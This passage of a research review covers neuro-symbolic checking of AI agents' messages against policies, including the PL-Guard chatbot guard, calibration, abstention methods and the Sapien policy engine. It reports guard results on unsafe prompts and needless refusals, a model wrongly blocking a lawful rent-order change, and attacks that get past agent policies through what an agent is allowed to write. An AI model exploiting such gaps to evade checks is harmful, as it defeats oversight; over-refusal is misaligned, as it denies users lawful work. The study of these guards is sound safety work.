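The program raised the weakest model's scores by 25 to 40 points. With the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, a well-tuned prompt matched the program on two of the four tasks, and on coaching the search itself ended with a single question. So narrower questions help weak models most, as rule engines do. They also make weak models a serious alternative to strong ones. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3 235B, ran the programs written for GPT-5.4 nano and on average came close to the two reasoning models. Mazza and Levi estimate that running a program this way costs 9 to 47 times less than Gemini 3.1 Pro. They assembled the test sets themselves, and the sets are small, with 71 to 286 examples.

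Repeating the search without the counterexamples lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy, averaged over five searches, from 0.839 to 0.783 on coaching, from 0.865 to 0.813 on plans and from 0.782 to 0.744 on tiles, and left it unchanged on escalation. The three drops are statistically significant, but the drop on plans amounts to about four of the 81 test plans, and more than three quarters of the improvement over the plain policy remained without counterexamples.

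The programs also gave more stable answers. Over five runs on the tiles task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3 235B changed their answer at least once on 5% to 7% of the examples, compared with 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37% for GPT-5.5. Mazza and Levi chose this task because each example requires several decisions, which makes stable answers harder to achieve. Stable answers can still be wrong, since a classifier can misread the same sentence in every run. The narrower questions also may not be the only cause of the difference, because the cheap models answered without reasoning and the expensive ones reasoned first.

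### The teacher's reading

A model labels the counterexamples, so the same vagueness affects the labels. In one published example, a customer asks for a refund because a blender has not arrived, and the agent suggests checking the tracking page. The customer reports that somebody signed for the parcel and still wants a refund. After asking everyone at the address, the customer asks again. The agent logs the report and does not involve a human. The labeling model has to decide whether that was correct.

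Under the policy, a turn that brings "new information that changes the situation" does not count toward the three requests. The teacher classified the signature as such information because it turned a lost parcel into a disputed delivery. On this reading, the customer had not yet made the request three times, and the agent was right. The small model had counted three requests for the same refund, and many people would agree. The search still treats that answer as an error to correct.

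The rule that two labels must agree gives limited protection, because Opus 4.8 both writes and labels the examples and is likely to read an unclear clause the same way twice. The rule also discards examples on which the labels differ, and many of these are probably borderline cases, which the policy's owner would most want to see. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on the teacher's reading of the policy.

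Unlike a single judge, though, the program records its interpretation of the policy in words. The question the small model answered defined new information as something that changes "what the user fundamentally needs". The policy's owner can find that phrase and change it before the program handles another conversation.

### Right verdicts from wrong atoms

Almost all the supervision in SCOPE is on verdicts. Nobody labels the answers to the individual questions, and a verdict can be right when those answers are wrong. Researchers who train neural networks together with logical rules call this a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a way of classifying that fits the training verdicts as well as possible but uses concepts that do not have their intended meaning.

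Their main example has two predicates, pedestrian and red light, and a car must stop if either is present. Suppose the network learns to report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian. Every decision in training is still right, because the car must stop either way. But if somebody then reuses the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during emergencies.

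Marconato and colleagues also show how to count the shortcuts in an idealized setting. Let $g$ be the true combination of atoms, $f$ the rule, and $\alpha$ a function that gives the combination the classifier reports for each $g$. The number of classifiers that get every verdict right is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ f(\alpha(g)) = f(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data} \Big\}.$$

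In the escalation task, the verdict depends only on whether "escalation was warranted" and "the agent escalated" have the same truth value. Each of the four combinations of truth values has the same verdict as one other, so a classifier can label each combination in two ways without changing the verdict, which gives $2^4 = 16$ classifiers with perfect verdicts. One is correct, and the other 15 are shortcuts that get some atoms wrong. If each answer may depend only on its own atom, two classifiers remain, one that is always right and one that reverses both answers every time.

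How much separate questions help depends on the form of the norm. For "personal data without consent", $D \land \lnot C$, if the model is asked about personal data and consent separately, only the correct classifier gets every verdict right, provided that all four combinations occur in training. If the examples include no personal data that the person had agreed to share, a classifier that never finds consent also gets every verdict right. A drafter who collects test messages therefore needs examples of each combination, including the lawful ones that nobody complains about.

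*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out that shortcuts are possible in any architecture whenever the rules let a correct label follow from wrong concepts. SCOPE's questions are in English, and the small model already knows roughly what a refund or a human agent is, so it is unlikely to reverse both answers. Smaller errors that cancel out are more plausible. Suppose a customer has asked for a human twice, and the agent's last reply gives a telephone number, which the program's definition does not count as a transfer. If the model counts the customer's thanks as a third request and the number as a transfer, both atoms are wrong but the verdict is right. Step 2 will not examine this conversation, because its verdict is correct. A revision that repaired only one of the two questions could then make the verdict wrong, and so appear to make the program worse.

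This weakens the claim that each verdict is traceable to its reasons. The trace shows which answers produced the verdict, but Mazza and Levi report accuracy only for the verdicts, not for those answers. A company that used the "agent escalated" predicate on its own, for instance to plan call-centre staffing, would be relying on answers whose accuracy the paper does not report.

The most direct remedy is to label some atoms. Another is to use the same predicates in several rules, since a wrong reading that works for one rule will often fail for another. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review about a dozen remedies and conclude that the ones that work reliably tend to be expensive. One way to decide which concepts to label is to train five to ten networks that all get the verdicts right but are encouraged to differ in their concepts. Where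 the networks disagree about a concept, the verdicts do not determine it, so an annotator should look there first.

Shortcuts do not always appear. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), a network learned predicates such as "the robot points the object at a person" from photographs, mostly through labels that recorded only whether a safety rule was satisfied. They tested eight predicates separately, a test missing from SCOPE, and each was more accurate than two general vision-language models. This is thin evidence, because they used only five test images per predicate.

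### Cases that bind later cases

A teacher model has no authority to decide what a policy means, but a court or a company's privacy officer may. The philosopher John Horty, developing a proposal by Grant Lamond, has given a formal account of how past decisions bind later ones. *Closing the Loop* illustrates it with Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. In the example, a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and is dangerously fast, although people ride it for recreation. That decision ranks danger above recreation. A motorized scooter raises the same two considerations, so the next court must call it a vehicle. A child's tricycle gives no reason for the prohibition, so the court may not call it one. An ambulance is also fast and motorized, but no court has weighed its emergency function, so the next court may decide either way.

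Lawyers call such considerations factors. Suppose a decision-maker ruled for one side because of the factors $R$, although the factors $Q$ favoured the other side. The decision ranks $R$ above $Q$. In a new case, let $P'$ be the factors for the side that won and $Q'$ those against it. The earlier decision forces the same result if

$$R \subseteq P' \quad \text{and} \quad Q' \subseteq Q.$$

In words, the reason that won last time is present again, and the other side has nothing that it lacked last time.

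For example, the privacy officer might decide whether an employee consented to messages that tell an outsider only that the employee is away. The factors favouring consent are that the employee agreed in writing and did so without being asked. The factors against it are that the employee used general words such as "people" without naming a recipient and that the statement is more than a month old. Nine combinations of these factors include at least one on each side, and all nine are undecided at first.

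Maria's message, "Feel free to tell people I'm out this week", was recent, written and unprompted, but its wording was general. The officer finds no consent, because the agent cannot tell whether "people" includes outsiders. In this ruling, general wording outweighs both favourable factors together, which settles all six combinations that include it. In the next case, an employee was asked six weeks ago and wrote that the caterer may know. The officer finds consent because the statement is in writing. This settles two more combinations and leaves only one, an old statement that somebody volunteered but did not write down.

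How much a decision settles depends on how strong the losing side was. If the officer had found consent in Maria's case because she had put it in writing, that decision would have settled only two of the nine combinations.

Now Tom writes, unasked, "No objection if word gets round that I'm away." His remark has the same factors as Maria's, so the officer's decision about her also settles his case. In the earlier example, a classifier that judged consent directly found consent in Tom's sentence but not in Maria's. Here both get the same result, and the officer, rather than the model, chooses between the two defensible readings.

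*Closing the Loop* claims that precedent keeps narrowing the penumbra. This holds for a fixed list of factors, but because of open texture, a new factor can widen the penumbra again. Suppose an employee's manager was standing beside her when she agreed, a factor nobody had considered before. There are now three factors against consent and 21 contested combinations. The two decisions settle 14 of these, so the number undecided rises from one to seven.

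Recognizing factors is also grounding. A program can check the date of a statement and whether it is in writing. But someone has to read the earlier correspondence to find out whether the employee volunteered it, and only a reader can tell whether "whoever is cooking on Thursday" names a recipient. If the classifier misses the general wording in Tom's remark, the engine finds two factors for consent and none against, and returns "consented" with no sign of doubt. Still, "Does this sentence name a recipient?" is probably an easier question than "Did he consent?", and the officer has already weighed the factors, which is the step competent people are most likely to disagree about.

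### Cases as reading matter

A looser way to use decided cases is to give the classifier text drawn from them, much as von Cossel attaches legal notes to each leaf of a tree. Luo and colleagues tested this on 16 vague terms from Chinese law. For each term, a program found judgments that mentioned it, and a model extracted the sentences where the court explained why the term did or did not apply. From about 165 explanations per term, the model wrote an interpretation with a general analysis, example cases and advice on the judge's discretion. A model then read the facts of other cases and decided whether the term applied.

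One case concerned theft from a dwelling, which Chinese law usually punishes more severely than ordinary theft. A man stole from the home of a prostitute after paying her for sex. The court held that the home was not a dwelling for this purpose, because at the time it was a business open to customers, not a place of family life. The model classified it as a dwelling when given no interpretation, but reached the court's answer for similar reasons when given one drawn from past cases.

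The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 72B. Macro-F1 averages F1 scores so that the more common kinds of case do not dominate.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The statute only | 71.4% | 61.4 |
| An interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court | 72.1% | 66.5 |
| An interpretation by legal professionals | 72.1% | 65.3 |
| An interpretation it wrote without reading cases | 72.4% | 67.2 |
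| An interpretation it wrote from past cases | 75.0% | 70.9 |

A program that always answered "yes" would have been right about 67% of the time, because the terms applied in that share of the cases. Past cases raised the model's accuracy from about four points above that baseline to about eight, but a quarter of its answers were still wrong. The example cases were the most useful part of the interpretation. Without them, macro-F1 fell to 67.4, whereas removing the analysis or the advice on discretion lowered it by less than half a point.

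The same model, Qwen2.5 72B, had also extracted the reference labels from the courts' reasoning, although the labels proved highly accurate in a manual check. The model dates from 2024, and a current one may already know more of this case law. Boven and colleagues found that giving newer models up to ten earlier judgments made little difference, but they used only ten test cases, so they were unlikely to detect an improvement of four points.

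Two lawyers also rated the interpretations by legal professionals as more accurate than those drawn from past cases (7.7 versus 7.2 out of 10), but harder to read and less comprehensive. The model classified better with the interpretations drawn from past cases. A company that chooses its definitions by classification score alone may therefore end up with one that its own lawyers would correct.

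## What should the rules do when the classifier is unsure?

In Luo and colleagues' test of Chinese legal terms, the model was wrong about a quarter of the time even after reading past cases, and its yes-or-no answers didn't show which ones were wrong. A classifier could also report that it leans only slightly towards "yes", or that it found no evidence either way in the file. The rules can then require asking for help or holding back a message that a plain "yes" would have let through.

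### From token scores to a verdict

PL-Guard, the system by Chatterji and colleagues that acts on the most probable violation, gives each atom a probability. It guards a chatbot as follows:

1. Before any conversation, somebody writes the policy as predicates and rules in ProbLog, a logic programming language that accepts probabilities. One rule reports a harmful reply if the request concerns weapons and the reply gives step-by-step instructions.
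2. The chatbot's model drafts a reply to the user.
3. For each predicate, a model receives the request, the draft and a description of the predicate, and has to answer "True" or "False". The system reads off the probabilities $q_T$ and $q_F$ that the model assigns to these two words, and gives the atom the probability

$$\hat p = \frac{q_T}{q_T + q_F}.$$

4. ProbLog computes the probability of each rule's conclusion from its atoms, which it treats as independent.
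5. If a rule about harmful replies exceeds 0.5, the model refuses or rewrites the draft. If none does, but a rule about needless refusals exceeds 0.5, the model answers helpfully. Otherwise the draft stands.

When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, the chatbot drafted a refusal. The model gave 0.867 to "the reply refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". Their product is about 0.54, so the system had the chatbot answer the question.

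Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts made up of unsafe requests and harmless ones that may sound dangerous. Every method in the table used Phi-3, a small model from 2024. A newer model, Qwen3.5, judged the final replies.

| Guard | Harmful replies to 200 unsafe prompts | Needless refusals of 250 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
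| Single judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard, 4 predicates | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| PL-Guard, 8 predicates | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| PL-Guard, 16 predicates | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| PL-Guard, 24 predicates | 0.5% | 14.4% |

With 16 predicates, PL-Guard let through one harmful reply and refused 36 safe requests. The single judge, which read the draft and the whole policy at once, let through 12 harmful replies and refused 13 safe requests. Which guard is better depends on how much worse a harmful reply is than a refusal. The test does not show that the probabilities helped, because Chatterji and colleagues did not run the same predicates and rules with yes-or-no answers. Going from 4 predicates to 16 prevented only three harmful replies and five refusals, and they used these same prompts to choose the 16-predicate policy as their main version.

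PL-Guard compares each rule's probability with the threshold separately, so that many low probabilities do not combine to trigger an alarm, as they would for the ten rules at 10% each in the earlier example. But the resulting 65% chance of at least one violation would be a good reason to intervene. That figure is misleading only if a language model's score of 0.1 does not correspond to a 10% chance of violation.

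### Is a token score a probability of truth?

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 80% of the atoms it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. To test this, researchers group labelled cases by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its atoms that are true. They also have to state which score they are testing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated when the confidence it states in words is not, or the reverse.

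A token score is the probability that the model's next word is "True", which may not equal the probability that the atom is true. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured the difference on 490 pairs of answers, where a model had to pick the better answer in each pair. The group with the highest token scores averaged 0.98, but the favoured answer was better in only 61% of its pairs. When the model stated a probability instead, the top group averaged 0.88 and was right 76% of the time. On classification tasks, however, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that stated confidence got worse under a more careful evaluation, while token scores held steady. An operator therefore has to measure calibration for the specific model and predicates.

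Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not calibrated. In one of their examples, a user asked for another person's official record. The model gave 0.060 to "the request is harmful" and 0.107 to "the reply gives harmful instructions". ProbLog correctly multiplied these to get a 0.006 probability of a violation, so the system sent the draft, but the scores did not reflect the privacy risk. Whether this was an error is debatable, since the reply only directed the user to the responsible government office.

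Calibrated probabilities would let an operator choose the threshold by weighing costs. If missing a violation costs $L_m$ and blocking a lawful message costs $L_a$, then blocking is the better choice when $p\,L_m > (1-p)\,L_a$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{L_a}{L_a + L_m}.$$

If disclosing an illness is nine times as bad as holding back a harmless message, the engine should block a message when the probability that it discloses an illness reaches 0.1 instead of 0.5. This threshold is meaningful only if the classifier's scores are calibrated.

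In a borderline case, it can be unclear what the classifier's probability means. Suppose it gives Maria's consent a probability of 0.6. If the question is whether a signed form is in a locked cabinet, 0.6 is the chance that the form exists, and someone could check the calibration by opening many cabinets. If the question is whether her remark about being out this week counts as consent, there is no hidden fact to check. The number might mean that 60% of competent readers would call the remark consent, or that the privacy officer would probably rule that way. Researchers can calibrate for the first meaning with a poll and for the second with past rulings, but the results may differ. ProbLog multiplies all these numbers in the same way, whatever they mean. If there is a 70% chance that the caterer can identify Maria and 40% of readers see no consent, the product is 0.28, and it is hard to say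 what this is the probability of.

### A third truth value

A classifier can also return "unknown" and leave numbers out. The usual rules for combining three values come from the logician Stephen Kleene:

| $A$ | $B$ | $A$ and $B$ | $A$ or $B$ | not $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | unknown | unknown | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
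| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown | unknown |
| false | false | false | false | true |

Under the norm $V = D \land T \land \lnot C$, the message to the caterer contains personal data ($D$) and goes to a third party ($T$), so if consent ($C$) is unknown, the violation ($V$) is unknown too. If the same message goes to a colleague, $T$ is false and the engine can permit it without settling what Maria meant. *ACaM* (2026), a paper on security for AI agents that uses these tables, points out that resolving an unknown condition later can turn an unknown result into yes or no but can never reverse a result that is already yes or no. The engine can therefore act on a yes or no at once.

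The "not" column needs care in practice, because some programs treat "unknown" as just another label. Suppose a rule allows free text whenever the recipient's status is not "third party". A recipient of unknown status passes, since "unknown" and "third party" are different labels. *VEPA* (2026), a system in which a model repairs the rules that guard an agent, warns the model not to let missing information satisfy a negative condition. Kleene's table prevents this, because the negation of "unknown" is "unknown".

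Kleene's tables sometimes give "unknown" when the answer is already determined. Suppose the company must log a message if it contains personal data and the person consented, and also if it contains personal data and the person did not consent. If the message contains personal data but consent is unknown, both conditions are unknown, so the tables give "unknown" even though the company must log the message either way. A program can avoid this by trying every combination of values for the unknown atoms and checking whether the verdict ever changes. Supervaluationism, a philosophical account of vagueness, similarly counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise.

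An answer of "unknown" can also leave the reason for the doubt unclear. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes questions that the given facts leave open from questions that the facts settle but the model answers "unknown" because it is unstable or overcautious. Searching the company's files may help when facts are missing, but it will not fix the model's instability.

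### Support for and support against

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, ask the model separately whether it can verify each atom and whether it can refute it. For "Maria consented", the four combinations of answers mean different things.

| Verified? | Refuted? | What the rules receive |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consent |
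| No | Yes | No consent |
| Yes | Yes | Reasons on both sides |
| No | No | Nothing either way |

If $u$ records whether the model could verify an atom and $v$ whether it could refute it, the pairs combine as

$$\langle u_1, v_1\rangle \land \langle u_2, v_2\rangle = \langle u_1 \land u_2,\; v_1 \lor v_2\rangle, \qquad \lnot\langle u, v\rangle = \langle v, u\rangle.$$

So if the model both verifies and refutes Maria's consent, the violation is also both verified and refuted. If the recipient is a colleague, the violation is refuted and not verified, as under Kleene's table. The operator can use the extra value to decide what to do next. When the model finds nothing either way, someone can search the mailbox, and when it finds reasons on both sides, the privacy officer can decide.

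In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so conflicting answers about Maria would prove that Tom consented too. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. They applied it to 940 statements about drug safety, most of which the program had inferred. They found 92 contradictions, including one about an inferred claim that opioids are not addictive, and the rest of the knowledge base remained usable.

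They also prove that the reasoning is sound and complete, meaning that the program can derive everything that holds under every assignment of pairs a model could supply, and nothing else. The proof requires an atom to keep the same value throughout, so the program stores the first value it obtains and reuses it, even if it is wrong. The theorems concern "the reasoner's treatment of atomic valuations, not the quality of the valuations themselves".

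Allen and colleagues tested the quality of the values by running six models, now old, on 800 factual questions with proposed answers. When the models had to judge both sides, they gave a definite answer to only 54% of the questions. Their macro-F1 on those was about 6 points higher than when they answered a single true-or-false question for all 800. That is a modest gain for leaving out nearly half the questions, since dropping hard questions raises almost any classifier's score. The models both verified and refuted a claim more often than they did neither. In one breakdown, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the claims and the Claude models only 20%, so a finding of reasons on both sides may depend more on the model than on the case.

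### A set of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee even when the classifier's scores are poor. Its common form, which *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) summarises, needs calibration cases with reference labels. Suppose the privacy officer has labelled 19 remarks as consent or not, and the company accepts an error rate $\alpha$ of 10%.

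1. For each remark, a program computes how badly the classifier's score fits the officer's label, as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that label. If the classifier gave 0.8 to consent, the misfit is 0.2 if the officer found consent and 0.8 if not.
2. The program sorts the $n = 19$ misfits from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil = \lceil 0.9 \times 20 \rceil = 18.$$

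Say it is 0.7.

3. For a new remark, the program keeps every label whose misfit is at most 0.7. If the classifier gives consent 0.95, only "consent" remains, because "no consent" has a misfit of 0.95. If it gives Maria's remark 0.6, the misfits are 0.4 and 0.6, so both labels stay and the rule engine receives "unknown".

If the new remark comes from the same pool as the others, the set contains the officer's label with a probability of at least 90%, because the remark's misfit is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions and so lands in the lowest 18 with probability 18/20. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives the full proof for a related method. With 19 cases, this method can guarantee 99% only by always keeping both labels, because the cutoff would have to be the twentieth-lowest misfit and there are only 19. Guaranteeing 99% without always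 keeping both labels takes at least 99 labelled remarks.

The guarantee limits misses across all remarks, which *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes from a limit on errors among the answers that a system actually gives. Suppose that in 100 remarks the program keeps both labels 60 times. Those 60 sets always contain the right label, so all ten permitted misses may fall among the other 40, and a quarter of the definite answers would be wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average. As *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains, easy cases can make up for hard ones, and nobody can guarantee exact coverage for each case without strong assumptions. The sets are meant to cover the officer's label, so if consent is a contested concept, another officer's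 labels might have produced different sets.

The guarantee depends on the new cases resembling the calibration cases. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling old and new cases together makes no statistical difference. This condition fails when employees start writing differently, the officer adopts a new test, or the company's agent begins to handle a new kind of message. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested a related method that does limit errors among the answers given. Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, on which the model usually performed worse than the target. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers.

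### What it costs to ask

An abstaining system needs somebody to take over. Kotte gives a lower limit on how often. If a classifier is wrong in a share $\mu$ of cases and the operator tolerates only $\alpha$ among the answers it uses, the system must abstain in at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of cases. For a consent classifier that is wrong 10% of the time and a target of 2%, this is 8.2%, or 82 of a thousand messages. That assumes its doubts fall only on its errors. In reality it will also doubt many correct answers, so the number will be higher. At two minutes each, even 82 referrals take nearly three hours.

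A program can ask fewer questions if it asks only about atoms that could change the verdict. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tried this on six medical risk scores. A model reads a patient's notes and marks each input as present, absent or unknown, with a supporting quotation, and a program discards any quotation that is not in the notes. The program then computes every total that the unknown inputs allow. On a score for chest pain, 0 to 3 points mean low risk and 4 to 6 moderate risk. If a patient has 2 documented points and a missing blood test could add up to 2 more, the program asks for the test. If the patient has 0 documented points, the program does not ask, because the total would be at most 2 and the risk would still be low.

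On 1,200 synthetic cases with a simulated doctor, this method was as accurate as asking about every gap (99.4%) and asked 0.92 questions per case instead of 1.78. When the program treated missing findings as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and 8.5% of patients ended up in a risk category that was too low. Accuracy also fell, to 87.0%, when the simulated doctor could not answer 10% of the questions and got 5% wrong, mostly because "don't know" answers left the risk category undecided.

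The same method would help with the thousand messages. If the consent classifier answered "unknown" for a tenth of them, asking about every unknown would mean 100 questions, but only about 20 would concern messages that contain personal data. Those questions would be harder than most of Vera Zúñiga's, because the privacy officer would have to make a decision about a remark like Maria's instead of reading a result, as with a blood test.

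Another way to choose which cases to refer is to have several models translate the same text into logic and check whether the translations agree. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a service Amazon sells that does this for chatbots' answers about company policies. A solver compares three translations of an answer. By default, the service approves the answer only if all three are logically equivalent and the rules entail its conclusion. If the translations differ, the operator receives two of them and a situation in which they lead to different results.

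An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers, three times each. With one translation, it approved 344 times, 27 of them wrongly. With three, it approved 179 times, 10 of them wrongly. Requiring agreement removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 right ones, and the share of valid answers the service approved fell from 28.0% to 14.9%. They report that soundness rose from 98.4% to 99.4%, but they define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. With three translations, 5.6% of approvals were still wrong.

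They regard a low approval rate as more work passed on rather than more failures, because the chatbot can revise its answer or a support agent can take over. On policies from six businesses, which people had checked beforehand, three rounds of automatic revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Checking one airline's refund policy took several hours of work. Checking for agreement also misses any misreading that all three models share, so those cases never reach a person.

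### Letting the model only forbid

An operator can also limit what the model's answer is able to change. Google's policy engine for agents, which Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe, combines exact conditions with questions to a model in a fixed way. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a file, notes.md, and e-mail the summary to Alice. Ordinary code checks that the agent has read the file, that Alice's is the only address and that the agent sends a single e-mail. A model then gets one narrow question, whether the e-mail faithfully summarises the file. If $E$ stands for the exact conditions and $M$ for the model's answer, the engine permits an action only when

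$$E \land M$$

is true. A wrong "yes" from the model can therefore never permit anything that $E$ forbids. Someone who tricks the model may get a false summary sent to Alice, but not the file sent to a stranger.

To test this, the researchers assumed a worst case in which an attacker fully controls the agent and the model answers "yes" to every question. The policies still blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on short tasks and 65% of 212 attacks on longer ones. These figures measure only the exact conditions, not how much the model's checks add. Of the attacks that got through, 82% on the short tasks and 84% on the longer ones depended on meaning, usually the content of a file or message that the agent was allowed to write.

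A wrong "no" has no such limit, since it can block any lawful action. In one task, the model refused a change to a "standing order" for rent because the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment. Agents with a policy completed one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks than agents without one. The exact conditions can also be wrong, because another model writes them from the user's request. In one case, the code searched for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

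The norm about messages does not have this form, because the model's answer that a message contains no personal data is enough to permit the agent to send it to anyone. To make the model's role one-sided, the company would have to set exact conditions first, for example that the agent may write only to approved suppliers and may mention an absence only if the register shows consent to that. The model could then block a particular text but could not make up for missing consent, so it would not matter how it read Maria's remark. The company would lose some lawful messages, including some to Maria's caterer, as it did with the register.

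Within the exact limits, the model's answer is still the only check on what the agent writes. The agent could send an approved supplier a message that reveals who is ill without naming anyone or mentioning an absence, and the engine will permit it if the model doesn't detect the disclosure.
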